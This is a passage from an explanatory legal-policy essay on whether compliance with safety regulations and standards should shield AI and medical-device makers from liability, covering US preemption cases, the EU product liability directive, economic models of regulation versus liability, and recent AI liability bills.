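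Most US courts treat compliance with government rules in a similar way. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Section 4 of its Restatement (Third) on product liability makes breach and compliance unequal:

- If a product breaches a safety statute or regulation, it is defective with respect to the risk that the rule was meant to reduce.
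- If it complies, the jury can take that into account but may still find a defect.

The inequality makes sense if safety rules are minimum requirements. The reference to a particular risk also matters, because passing an electrical safety test would not show that the bedside monitor reads breathing correctly. The accuracy test is more relevant, but it excluded patients like the woman who was harmed, so it is weak evidence that the monitor was safe for her.

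Some states give compliance more weight. A Florida statute presumes that a product is not defective if it met government rules designed to prevent the type of harm that occurred, though the claimant can rebut this. The presumption would have done little to help Tesla defend Autopilot's design, because no federal rule covered such systems.

By contrast, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude evidence of compliance in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023). A carpenter had fallen when the platform of a mobile scaffold gave way, and the maker wanted to show the jury that the scaffold met federal workplace rules and industry standards. The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the product and that compliance "does not prove any characteristic of the product". The court said such evidence draws attention to how careful the maker was and to what a standards body would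 think.

This reasoning is only partly convincing. A standard may contain test results, such as the load at which a platform fails, that would probably help a jury weigh a product's risk against its utility. But a maker can still present the load test without relying on anyone's certification, and the exclusion prevents jurors from treating a certificate as decisive.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviews 107 US decisions that discussed industry standards. It concludes that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that a breach is rarely enough by itself. It matters more whether the standard addressed the risk in question, applied to the defendant, and existed when the product was made.

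The weight courts give to regulations and standards also depends heavily on the type of claim. In a negligence case about a water pump company, a Washington court rejected the idea that regulations set the standard of care. In a case about bicycle helmets, a court let the maker show that it had met a federal standard. Another court considered industry standards largely irrelevant to a manufacturing defect claim, where the product is compared with its own design, but potentially useful in a design defect claim.

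The survey is better evidence of the range of arguments than of how often each one succeeds. Hurwitz and Lu found the decisions through keyword searches and do not claim that the set is complete or representative. Reported decisions exclude most settlements, and if everyone in a case accepted that compliance settled the matter, the decision might never discuss compliance. Hurwitz and Lu also gave their case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey section. They revised the draft and report having to press the model about incorrect citations. Their main conclusion is still credible because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and section 4.

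Courts will probably give early AI standards even less weight than older ones. A committee that writes a standard before a technology is in wide use has to rely mostly on predictions, whereas an established standard may draw on decades of experience with accidents.

### When federal approval blocks a claim

The main exception is preemption, on which the US Supreme Court has reached different results for different products:

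| Case | Product | What federal authorities had done | Did federal law block the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Pacemaker | Cleared it as equivalent to an older device | No |
| *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | Car without an airbag | Deliberately given makers a choice of restraints | Yes |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Heart catheter | Approved it after a full review | Yes |
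| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Anti-nausea drug | Approved its label | No |
| *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) | Minivan with a lap belt | Allowed either of two kinds of belt | No |
| *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) | Weedkiller | Approved its label without a cancer warning | Yes |

The results depend on the wording of each statute and on what the regulator decided. The medical device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel*, a catheter burst in a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had fully approved the device, and the maker could not change the design without the agency's permission. The court held that a jury verdict against that design would be an additional state requirement.

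In *Lohr*, the pacemaker had only 510(k) clearance. The court reasoned that the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older device and had not required any particular design. At the time, full approval took an average of 1,200 hours of review, and 510(k) clearance took 20.

*Riegel* allows claims that a maker broke FDA requirements, so a patient can still sue over a unit that departed from its approved design. But claims over a specification gap usually fail, because they depend on showing that the approved design was wrong.

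Under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", but a court can still block a claim that would defeat an important aim of the regulators. In *Geier*, the court blocked the claim because regulators had wanted a mix of airbags and other restraints, and a verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that plan. In *Williamson*, regulators had also allowed a choice, between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain seats. The court let that claim go ahead because regulators had allowed the choice mainly because of cost, and keeping it open was not an important aim.

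An injured person could usually sue over how a driverless car drives, because federal standards do not cover its driving decisions and a state verdict would not conflict with them. That could change if federal regulators wrote a standard for automated driving that deliberately left some choices to manufacturers.

The statute has no general clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices. Diana Levine lost her arm after a clinician injected a drug by a risky method, and she argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. The maker replied that the FDA had approved the label. The court ruled for Levine because the rules allowed the company to strengthen a warning without waiting for FDA approval.

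*Durnell* is the newest of these decisions. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million after he blamed his cancer on Roundup, a weedkiller. The EPA had registered the product and approved its label without requiring a cancer warning. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto on 25 June 2026 (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the court held that the jury's verdict imposed such a requirement (National Law Review). Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented (Holland & Knight, 2026).

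The law firm Dechert expects the decision's reasoning to extend to other products whose statutes contain similar clauses, such as non-prescription drugs and cosmetics. It may, but the decision concerned warnings on a label, so it is less useful to a company accused of a dangerous design. It does not help a company whose product falls under no such statute.

### What this means for AI devices

Only about 21 of the AI device authorisations that Alshahrani counted were full approvals, and *Riegel* protects the makers of those devices. Most of the rest went through 510(k), so *Lohr* applies and an injured patient can usually bring a design claim. The family of the patient on the bedside monitor would be in this position.

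Makers can argue that the 510(k) process has become much more demanding since 1996. They have a better argument where the FDA has set specific requirements for a type of device, as it often does when it accepts a new type through De Novo. In 1997, a federal appeals court blocked a claim about warnings on tampons, which are also regulated as devices, because the FDA had prescribed what the warnings had to contain. A similar rule on how makers must describe an AI device's accuracy could block a claim that a maker should have described it differently.

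Clearance may not even help the maker as evidence. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep a surgical mesh's 510(k) clearance from the jury, because the clearance process had little to do with safety and explaining it could have confused jurors.

No federal statute offers developers of general-purpose AI models an approval that carries this kind of protection. The Raines' claims against OpenAI, for instance, concern a design that no federal agency approved.

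### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has replaced its 1985 law on defective products with Directive 2024/2853. The new directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products. A substantial software update can count as a new product, so an old device may come under the new rules.

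The directive treats software as a product whether or not it comes inside a machine, a question American courts still argue about. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Claimants can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so investors who lost money in a flash crash could not claim under it.

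A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, any recall, and the needs of the people the product is intended for. That last factor would help the family of a patient with a curved spine, since the monitor's instructions covered all adults. A later improvement does not by itself make the older version defective.

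Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they present a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

1. The company fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
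3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

These presumptions give little help to the victim of a compliant system, which broke no mandatory rule and may have shown a believable number without any obvious malfunction. A further presumption is more useful. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant can succeed by showing that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

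The directive gives a compliant maker a narrow defence against liability, which applies if the defect resulted from following a legal requirement. Suppose the law required monitors to average readings over 60 seconds, and the resulting delay prevented an alarm from sounding in time. The maker could rely on the defence because it had no lawful alternative. The defence would not cover the patients with curved spines, because no rule stopped the maker from including them in the test.

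The maker also has a defence if it can show that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available would not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. An oximeter maker would struggle to use this defence for errors linked to skin colour, which researchers had reported by 2005. The monitor company would have a similar problem if doctors already knew that a curved spine changes how the chest moves. Member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances.

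Under the old law, a maker could often avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect results from software, an update or a missing security or safety update within the maker's control. A company that can send updates to its monitors usually keeps that control. The defence that a risk was undiscoverable also depends on what becomes known while the maker has control, so a company cannot ignore a danger that researchers find two years after release.

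The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault instead of a defective product. It would have made it easier to link a company's carelessness to what its AI system did, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Someone who wants to sue a hospital or an employer for using an AI system carelessly therefore still depends on national law, which differs between countries.

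### The certifier and the regulator

Claimants may seek compensation from others if the maker has no money. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Surgeons had put them into hundreds of thousands of women by the time French authorities withdrew them in 2010. PIP went out of business, and many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified its quality system.

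Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV Rheinland should have made unannounced visits to PIP or checked its purchase records, which would have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to do either, and had to act only if it had evidence that the devices might not comply. The court left national courts to decide whether a notified body owed patients compensation.

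National courts then reached different conclusions. Schmitt lost in Germany because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such evidence. In a 2020 case, the same court accepted that a careless notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law has since required certifiers of higher-risk medical devices to make unannounced visits.

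A specification gap would be harder to blame on a certifier. PIP's implants departed from their approved specification, so a closer inspection could have exposed the problem. The bedside monitor met its specification and would have passed any honest inspection. To win against its certifier, the family would have to show that the certifier had a duty to question the test itself, for instance by comparing the patients in the study with those described in the instructions.

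The regulator is usually better protected. People can sue the US government for negligence, but not over decisions that require a judgement about policy. In 1984, the Supreme Court applied this exception to a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 that killed more than 120 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after checking only some of the maker's work, and the court treated the decision about how much to check as a matter of policy.

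The protection ends where the law gives officials no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required, and the court let the case proceed. By the same reasoning, the FDA would probably be immune from liability for recommending too few oximeter volunteers with dark skin, but not for failing to require a test that the law mandated.

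### The deployer

The hospital's liability depends on what it knew and how it used the monitor. If it followed the instructions and had no warning of the problem, it has a good defence to a negligence claim. If the company had warned the hospital about curved spines and nobody told the nurses, the family would have a strong claim against the hospital, and the company would argue that the hospital caused the harm.

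The contract between the hospital and the company may decide which of them finally pays, but it normally cannot take away the rights of a patient who never signed it. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that AI developers use such contracts to distance themselves from the harm their products cause. A developer can also distance itself by blaming the human supervisor who should have stepped in, even if that person had no realistic way of spotting the error. Blaming the supervisor is easier to justify in *Benavides*, because McGee only had to look up to see the stop sign.

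Under a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts cites a similar, earlier argument by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument. The California law does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the blame.

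How courts divide the loss matters when one party cannot pay. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed compensatory damages only for its 33 per cent share. Under the EU directive, a maker whose defective product contributed to an injury owes the full compensation even if a third party was also at fault, and can then try to recover part of it from the third party. The maker, rather than the victim, therefore bears the risk that a careless driver has no money, although European awards tend to be much smaller.

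### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

Britain has different rules for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person, who does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The Act applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves.

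The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. It still has to prove a defect or negligence in the usual way, so the specification is still disputed, but the dispute is between two companies that can afford engineers and lawyers, and the victim does not have to wait for the result.

If the Cruise crash in San Francisco had happened in Britain with a car recognised as self-driving, the insurer would have had to compensate the pedestrian for the injuries the car caused. It could have argued for paying less because she was crossing against the signal. It could then have claimed against Cruise, arguing that the rule to pull over after a collision was dangerous when the software could not tell whether someone was under the car.

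The insurer can refuse to compensate an owner who was injured because they altered the software in a forbidden way or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. If such an accident injures someone else, the insurer must still pay that person, but it may be able to recover the money from the owner.

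## Whether compliance should shield developers

Most American courts would let the family of the patient on the bedside monitor sue the monitor's maker, even though the device met its specification. Lawmakers could prevent such suits by passing a compliance shield, and some recent AI bills contain one. A shield affects both who pays for injuries and how careful developers are.

### How regulation and liability make companies careful

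Regulation works before an accident, by requiring precautions. Liability works through the threat of having to pay afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between them, which apply roughly as follows:

| Consideration | Liability works better when | Regulation works better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the regulator | The regulator knows more than the company |
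| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Chance of a claim | Victims can tell who harmed them | The harm is thinly spread or appears years later |
| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | A rule is cheap to check and lawsuits would be many |

In a hypothetical example, a developer's product meets its specification, but the developer knows of a hazard that the regulator missed. The hazard has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, an expected loss of $5 million. A precaution costing $2 million would remove the hazard.

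| Situation | Expected liability without the precaution | Developer's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full shield | Nothing | Save the $2 million |
| Full liability, ample assets | $5 million | Take the precaution |
| Full liability, assets of $30 million | $1.5 million | Save the $2 million |
| Ample assets, but only one chance in three that victims claim successfully | $1.7 million | Save the $2 million |

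The company with $30 million cannot lose more than it has, so liability alone does not make it take the precaution. Regulation is needed too. The regulator doesn't know about this hazard and so cannot write a rule against it, but it could require developers to report known hazards or to carry insurance. An insurer that covered the full $100 million and could detect the hazard would charge about $5 million more in premiums if the company skipped the precaution.

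*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) reached a similar result for the general case. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability falls short because some companies escape claims or cannot pay them. Using both is generally better than using either alone. The legal minimum restrains companies that liability would not deter. The threat of claims gives the others a reason to do more than the minimum, but a full shield for compliant companies would remove that threat.

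Courts also have a cost advantage over regulators. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a regulator checks companies whether or not they cause harm, while a court examines a company's care only after harm. If 10 of 1,000 products injure someone, the budget for checking all 1,000 would pay for 100 times as much scrutiny of each of those 10. This closer examination may find a hazard that a routine review missed, though too late to protect the first victim.

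### When companies cannot predict the courts

Under negligence law, a company may not know in advance how much care a court will expect. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987 working paper, published in revised form in 1990), Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen showed that this uncertainty weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a careless company might escape liability, but also strengthens it, because each extra precaution raises the chance of escaping liability altogether. If the uncertainty is large enough, companies take too little care. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with an unclear legal standard, and the standard for AI is similarly unclear now.

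Suppose the monitor company can run up to five rounds of patient testing at $1 million each. It believes that half of all courts would expect one round and half would expect five. If it ran fewer rounds than the court expects, it pays for all the harm. The figures are in millions of dollars:

| Rounds | Expected harm | Testing plus harm | Company's expected cost | Company's expected cost with a legal minimum of two rounds |
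|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | Not allowed |
| 1 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | Not allowed |
| 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | **3.6** | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | **4.5** | 3.75 | **4.5** |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Three rounds would be best for society as a whole, but two are cheapest for the company. The last column follows Kolstad and colleagues' assumption that a legal minimum rules out the lenient courts and leaves only the strict ones. The company then runs three rounds, although the law requires only two. This illustrates their main conclusion that, where regulation and negligence claims work together, the legal minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of care.

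If compliance fully shielded the company from liability, the company would stop at two rounds. The regulator would have to know that three was the right number and require it.

The conclusion depends heavily on how courts respond to the minimum. If the lenient courts started expecting two rounds instead of one, the company would stay at two. In the model, a stricter minimum can also add to waste when companies know fairly well what courts expect, because they may already take too much care for fear of falling just short. Limiting liability might help in such a case.

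Under strict liability, a company that could pay damages would choose three rounds without any regulation, because it would have to pay for all the harm. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that this rule should apply to AI because it moves risk from the public to the companies hoping to profit.

### The case for a shield

A company can't plan for what juries in 50 states may decide years later the way it can plan for a test. *The Use of Independent Standards*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, argues that manufacturers could work to definite standards if they knew that courts would presume compliant products free of defects. Without that assurance, a court may wrongly find a careful company liable, and the fear of losing in court may keep useful products off the market.

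In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of plastic for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers. A 2022 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that after these lawsuits, new implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Congress gave material suppliers legal protection in 1998.

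The study is good evidence that liability can discourage invention, though patents do not measure patients' health. It is weaker evidence for protecting AI developers, because a developer usually knows its own product better than anyone, while a plastics supplier knows little about the implant and earns little from it.

Another argument for shielding developers is that regulators are better placed than juries to judge a risk. When the FDA approves a device, it weighs the harm to some patients against the benefit to others, while a jury sees only the injured person. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in *Riegel*, the decision protecting makers of fully approved devices, writing that "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court".

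For widely sold products, liability may also add little safety for its cost. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that regulation and the fear of losing customers already push makers towards safety. They estimate that legal and administrative expenses come to about a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, proposed in 2025 that governments authorise private bodies to set standards for advanced AI. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse of the models. Private bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature, and the protection would give developers a reason to accept scrutiny that no law yet requires.

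A product can injure some people and still save many more. In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed that a crash by a fully functioning automated vehicle should not by itself make the manufacturer liable if testing before sale showed that the vehicle was at least twice as safe as conventional ones and the manufacturer disclosed the remaining risk. The manufacturer would remain liable for faulty hardware and programming errors. Federal regulators could adopt the same test, which would give companies a single national rule.

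### The case against

The developer is usually the first to learn of a gap in the specification. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot responded slowly to MCAS, and the company did not tell the FAA. If approval protected companies from claims, they would have less reason to act on such a result and more reason to keep quiet about it.

Standards are also slow to change. The FDA did not propose comparing oximeter errors between skin tones until 2025, 20 years after researchers had reported the problem. If compliance had shielded makers from liability, they could have sold the same devices throughout those years without fearing lawsuits over the error. According to the Mackinac Center, courts have resisted treating compliance as a defence partly because doing so would discourage makers from improving on the standard.

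Shielding developers who comply may weaken the standards. Companies that help to write a standard already save testing costs if it is lenient. If compliance also blocked injury claims, they would gain more from weakening it. The private bodies Ball proposes would also be tempted to set lenient standards, because they would compete for developers' business. He would have the government oversee them and withdraw authorisation from those that did poorly, but a government may not notice a lenient standard until someone is hurt.

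A shield also leaves the cost of an injury with the victim. The patient whose breathing the monitor misread may need care for years, and her family had no say in which patients the company tested.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in 2024 that AI developers should be strictly liable for some harms rather than shielded. He was particularly concerned about disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage to a power grid, and the same fault had one chance in 1,000 of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, which an ordinary damages award would not include. Weil would let courts add punitive damages to reflect this risk, so that companies pay for near misses while they still can. He also proposed compulsory insurance.

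Defenders of a shield can object that nobody knows the chance of such a disaster. If it were one in 100,000, the extra sum would be $1 million instead of $100 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. This is a serious problem for the punitive awards, but it doesn't affect the argument for compensating the people who were actually hurt.

### Omissions and deliberate choices

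The argument from expert judgement is strongest when experts considered the risk in question. Suppose the FDA had allowed the monitor an error of up to two breaths a minute, because a tighter limit would make monitors too expensive for many hospitals. A jury that demanded greater accuracy would be overruling a choice made on behalf of all patients. But the FDA never weighed the danger to patients with curved spines, because the test left them out, so a jury that considered their safety would not be overruling any expert judgement.

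A shield could therefore cover only the risks that the regulator examined and accepted. The parties would still argue about what the regulator had considered, but its records could settle many of those disputes. Such a shield would give developers little protection in most cases where a compliant system exposes a gap in the specification.

The argument for shielding products that save lives is stronger for medicine than for cars. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people on certain roads, automated cars would injure 20, and each injury costs $500,000. If everyone pays for the injuries they cause, the human drivers owe $50 million and the car company owes $10 million, so the safer car has an advantage even without a shield. That advantage shrinks if many drivers are uninsured, or if juries award more against a large company than against a driver. A medical device that saves 100 patients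 and injures five has no such advantage, because no one owes damages for the harm a disease causes. The device's maker owes compensation for the five injuries and is rewarded for saving the 100 patients only through the price of the device.

Geistfeld's test could also shield a developer from liability for a dangerous behaviour. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, but its reported 82 per cent reduction in injury-causing crashes makes them more than twice as safe. Geistfeld would keep liability for programming errors, so an injured child's family would argue that the conflict between the two rules was a bug, while Waymo would argue that the system was fully functioning.

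A company can make its liability costs predictable without a shield by buying insurance, which turns an uncertain damages award into a known premium. Opponents of shields add that if no insurer will cover a product, that is a sign that the product may be dangerous. This is only partly right for AI, since insurers may also refuse because they have too few past claims to set a price.

### Approved medical devices after Riegel

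The effects of *Riegel* are clearest in the case of the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connected Medtronic's implanted defibrillators to the heart. The FDA had approved the wire as a change to an earlier product, without requiring a new trial in patients. Medtronic stopped selling it in October 2007 because it could fracture and cause painful, unnecessary shocks or keep the defibrillator from working in an emergency. By then, doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the wires worldwide.

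Thousands of patients sued. In January 2009, a federal judge dismissed their main claims because of *Riegel*, and an appeals court agreed in October 2010. Medtronic settled about 8,100 claims that month for $268 million, an average of roughly $33,000 each before legal fees. These patients received some compensation despite the shield, but they had to negotiate for it after losing in court.

It is harder to say whether the decision made approved devices more dangerous. A researcher could compare injury reports for fully approved and 510(k) devices before and after 2008, but any difference could have causes other than the shield. The fully approved group contains more life-sustaining implants, and reports rise with sales and publicity as well as with injuries.

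### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

From 1996, Michigan gave drug makers almost complete protection from liability if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from across the country. Michigan's law kept most of the state's claimants from recovering anything. In 2011, a state appeals court held that the law also barred Michigan itself from recovering what its public health programme had spent on the drug.

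The law had an exception for companies that withheld or misrepresented information that the FDA required. In 2004, a federal appeals court made the exception largely unusable by ruling that patients could not prove the deception themselves and had to rely on a finding by the FDA. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split 4–4 on the question in 2008, which left the conflict unresolved.

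Michigan repealed its immunity for drug makers in December 2023, effective the following February. The state's experience shows how a shield affects compensation but gives little evidence of how it affects safety. Michigan has about 3 per cent of the US population, and companies sell the same drugs in every state, so a drug maker deciding how much to spend on safety still had to consider claims from the other 97 per cent. A national shield for AI developers would remove that pressure.

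### The vaccine compensation scheme

Congress protected vaccine makers in 1986 because lawsuits threatened the supply of childhood vaccines. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court noted that suits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had grown from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Many of the suits blamed the vaccine for lasting brain damage, a link that later research largely failed to support.

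The 1986 law protected vaccine makers from some lawsuits and set up a fund to compensate injured people. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Before suing, injured people must apply to a special federal court, where they do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective. For certain listed injuries that begin within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine was the cause. People who reject the result can still sue the maker, but after *Bruesewitz* they cannot claim that it should have designed a safer vaccine.

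By 2025, the scheme had compensated more than 12,000 claims and paid out roughly $5 billion. Manufacturers kept supplying vaccines and introduced new ones, including a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects. This is consistent with the liability shield having worked, but there was no comparable national market without a shield to compare against, and government purchases and research also supported the industry.

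Claimants have had a mixed experience. Many cases take years. Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986, and inflation has since cut the cap's value by about two-thirds.

A second federal scheme covers emergency products, including Covid-19 vaccines. It gives companies broader protection and claimants fewer rights. By mid-2025, people had filed more than 13,000 claims about Covid products, and only a few dozen had received money. A compensation fund can therefore replace lawsuits and still provide little help to injured people.

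### What the AI bills would protect

The Trump administration has favoured liability over new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents show how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customers. If a government relies on liability claims instead of rules, a broad shield for compliant developers would leave them under little pressure from either.

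The main proposals and laws that offer protection differ in what a developer has to do to earn it:

| Measure | What protection depends on | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, early version | Certification by a private body that the state has approved | Claims for injury and property damage | Introduced in 2025; did not become law that year |
| RISE Act (federal) | Publishing a model card and key design specifications | Errors when licensed professionals use the product | Introduced in June 2025 |
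| Texas's AI governance law | Finding the violation through testing, for example, or through internal review under a recognised risk framework | The state's penalties under that law | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishing safety and transparency documents, and not causing the harm intentionally or recklessly | Disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause $1 billion of damage | Introduced in 2026 |

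SB 813 is close to Ball's proposal. The bill's value would depend on the private certifiers, since a developer could use their approval as a defence even if their tests had missed the hazard.

The RISE Act would require disclosure instead of certification. The bill's sponsor, quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, says a developer must publish enough for doctors, lawyers and engineers to understand the product. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* (2025) reports that these professionals would remain liable for errors in their work, and that the bill's protection would not cover self-driving vehicles or reckless developers. The arrangement makes sense if the published documents reveal the danger, but if they omit it, a doctor may have to pay damages for harm from a flaw that only the developer could have found.

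Texas's protection is much narrower. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence reduces a company's exposure to state penalties but does not affect ordinary injury claims. It also rewards companies for looking for their own violations, which is a better incentive than rewarding them for holding a certificate.

The Illinois bill has the oddest boundary, because a developer could be liable for injuring 99 people and protected after injuring 100. By Shavell's reasoning, regulation should be strongest for the largest disasters, where liability is a weak deterrent because the damage would exceed the company's assets. The bill's supporters could cite that weakness in defense of the shield, but under the bill, developers mainly have to publish documents that they write themselves.

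### Bills that keep or extend liability

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill Representative Latta introduced in the U.S. Congress in February, would require makers of automated vehicles to develop a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to cover responses to school buses and compliance with state traffic law. States could not ban the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed one. However, compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so an injured person could generally still sue.

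That clause may protect victims less than it seems to. The current vehicle safety statute contains almost the same words, and the Supreme Court still blocked the airbag claim in *Geier*. The bill as introduced also has a small specification gap. It requires manufacturers to show that they meet the abilities listed in paragraph 5, which is about a report to Congress. The list is in paragraph 4.

The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue AI developers. According to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), it would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute in American courts over whether software is a product. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise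 and strict liability. A company that deploys the system could also be liable if it misused or altered the product without permission. That company could ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and able to pay, but not if the developer had too few assets.

Several newer proposals respond to AI agents that act on their own. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. This would matter to someone like the patient on the monitor, who never agreed to the developer's terms. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents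 civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

A separate group of senators has discussed a broader bill on catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would impose a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

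The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The override's effect would depend largely on its wording. If it covered only state rules written for AI, injured people could still rely on ordinary tort law. If it covered every state requirement for the models, courts might read it to bar tort claims too, as the Supreme Court read the device statute in *Riegel*, and it could shield developers without saying so. A duty that only the government can enforce would not compensate injured people.

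The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, is more explicit about this. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would override certain state AI rules but allow states to give people greater protection. It also reports that a general clause preserving other laws could leave considerable room for state consumer law.

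### Partial protection

Lawmakers can also give developers some protection without blocking every claim. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), which compares several approaches to harm caused by AI agents, calls for more work on combining them. The table below applies four intermediate designs to the developer that could prevent an expected $5 million of harm for $2 million, assuming it can pay any award.

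| Design | Expected liability without the precaution | Does the developer act? |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption that defeats half of the valid claims | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Protection from punitive damages only | $5 million | Yes |
| Shield that the developer loses if it hides a known hazard | $5 million if it stays silent | Yes, or it tells the regulator |
| Liability cap of $50 million, with a fund for the rest | $2.5 million | Yes |

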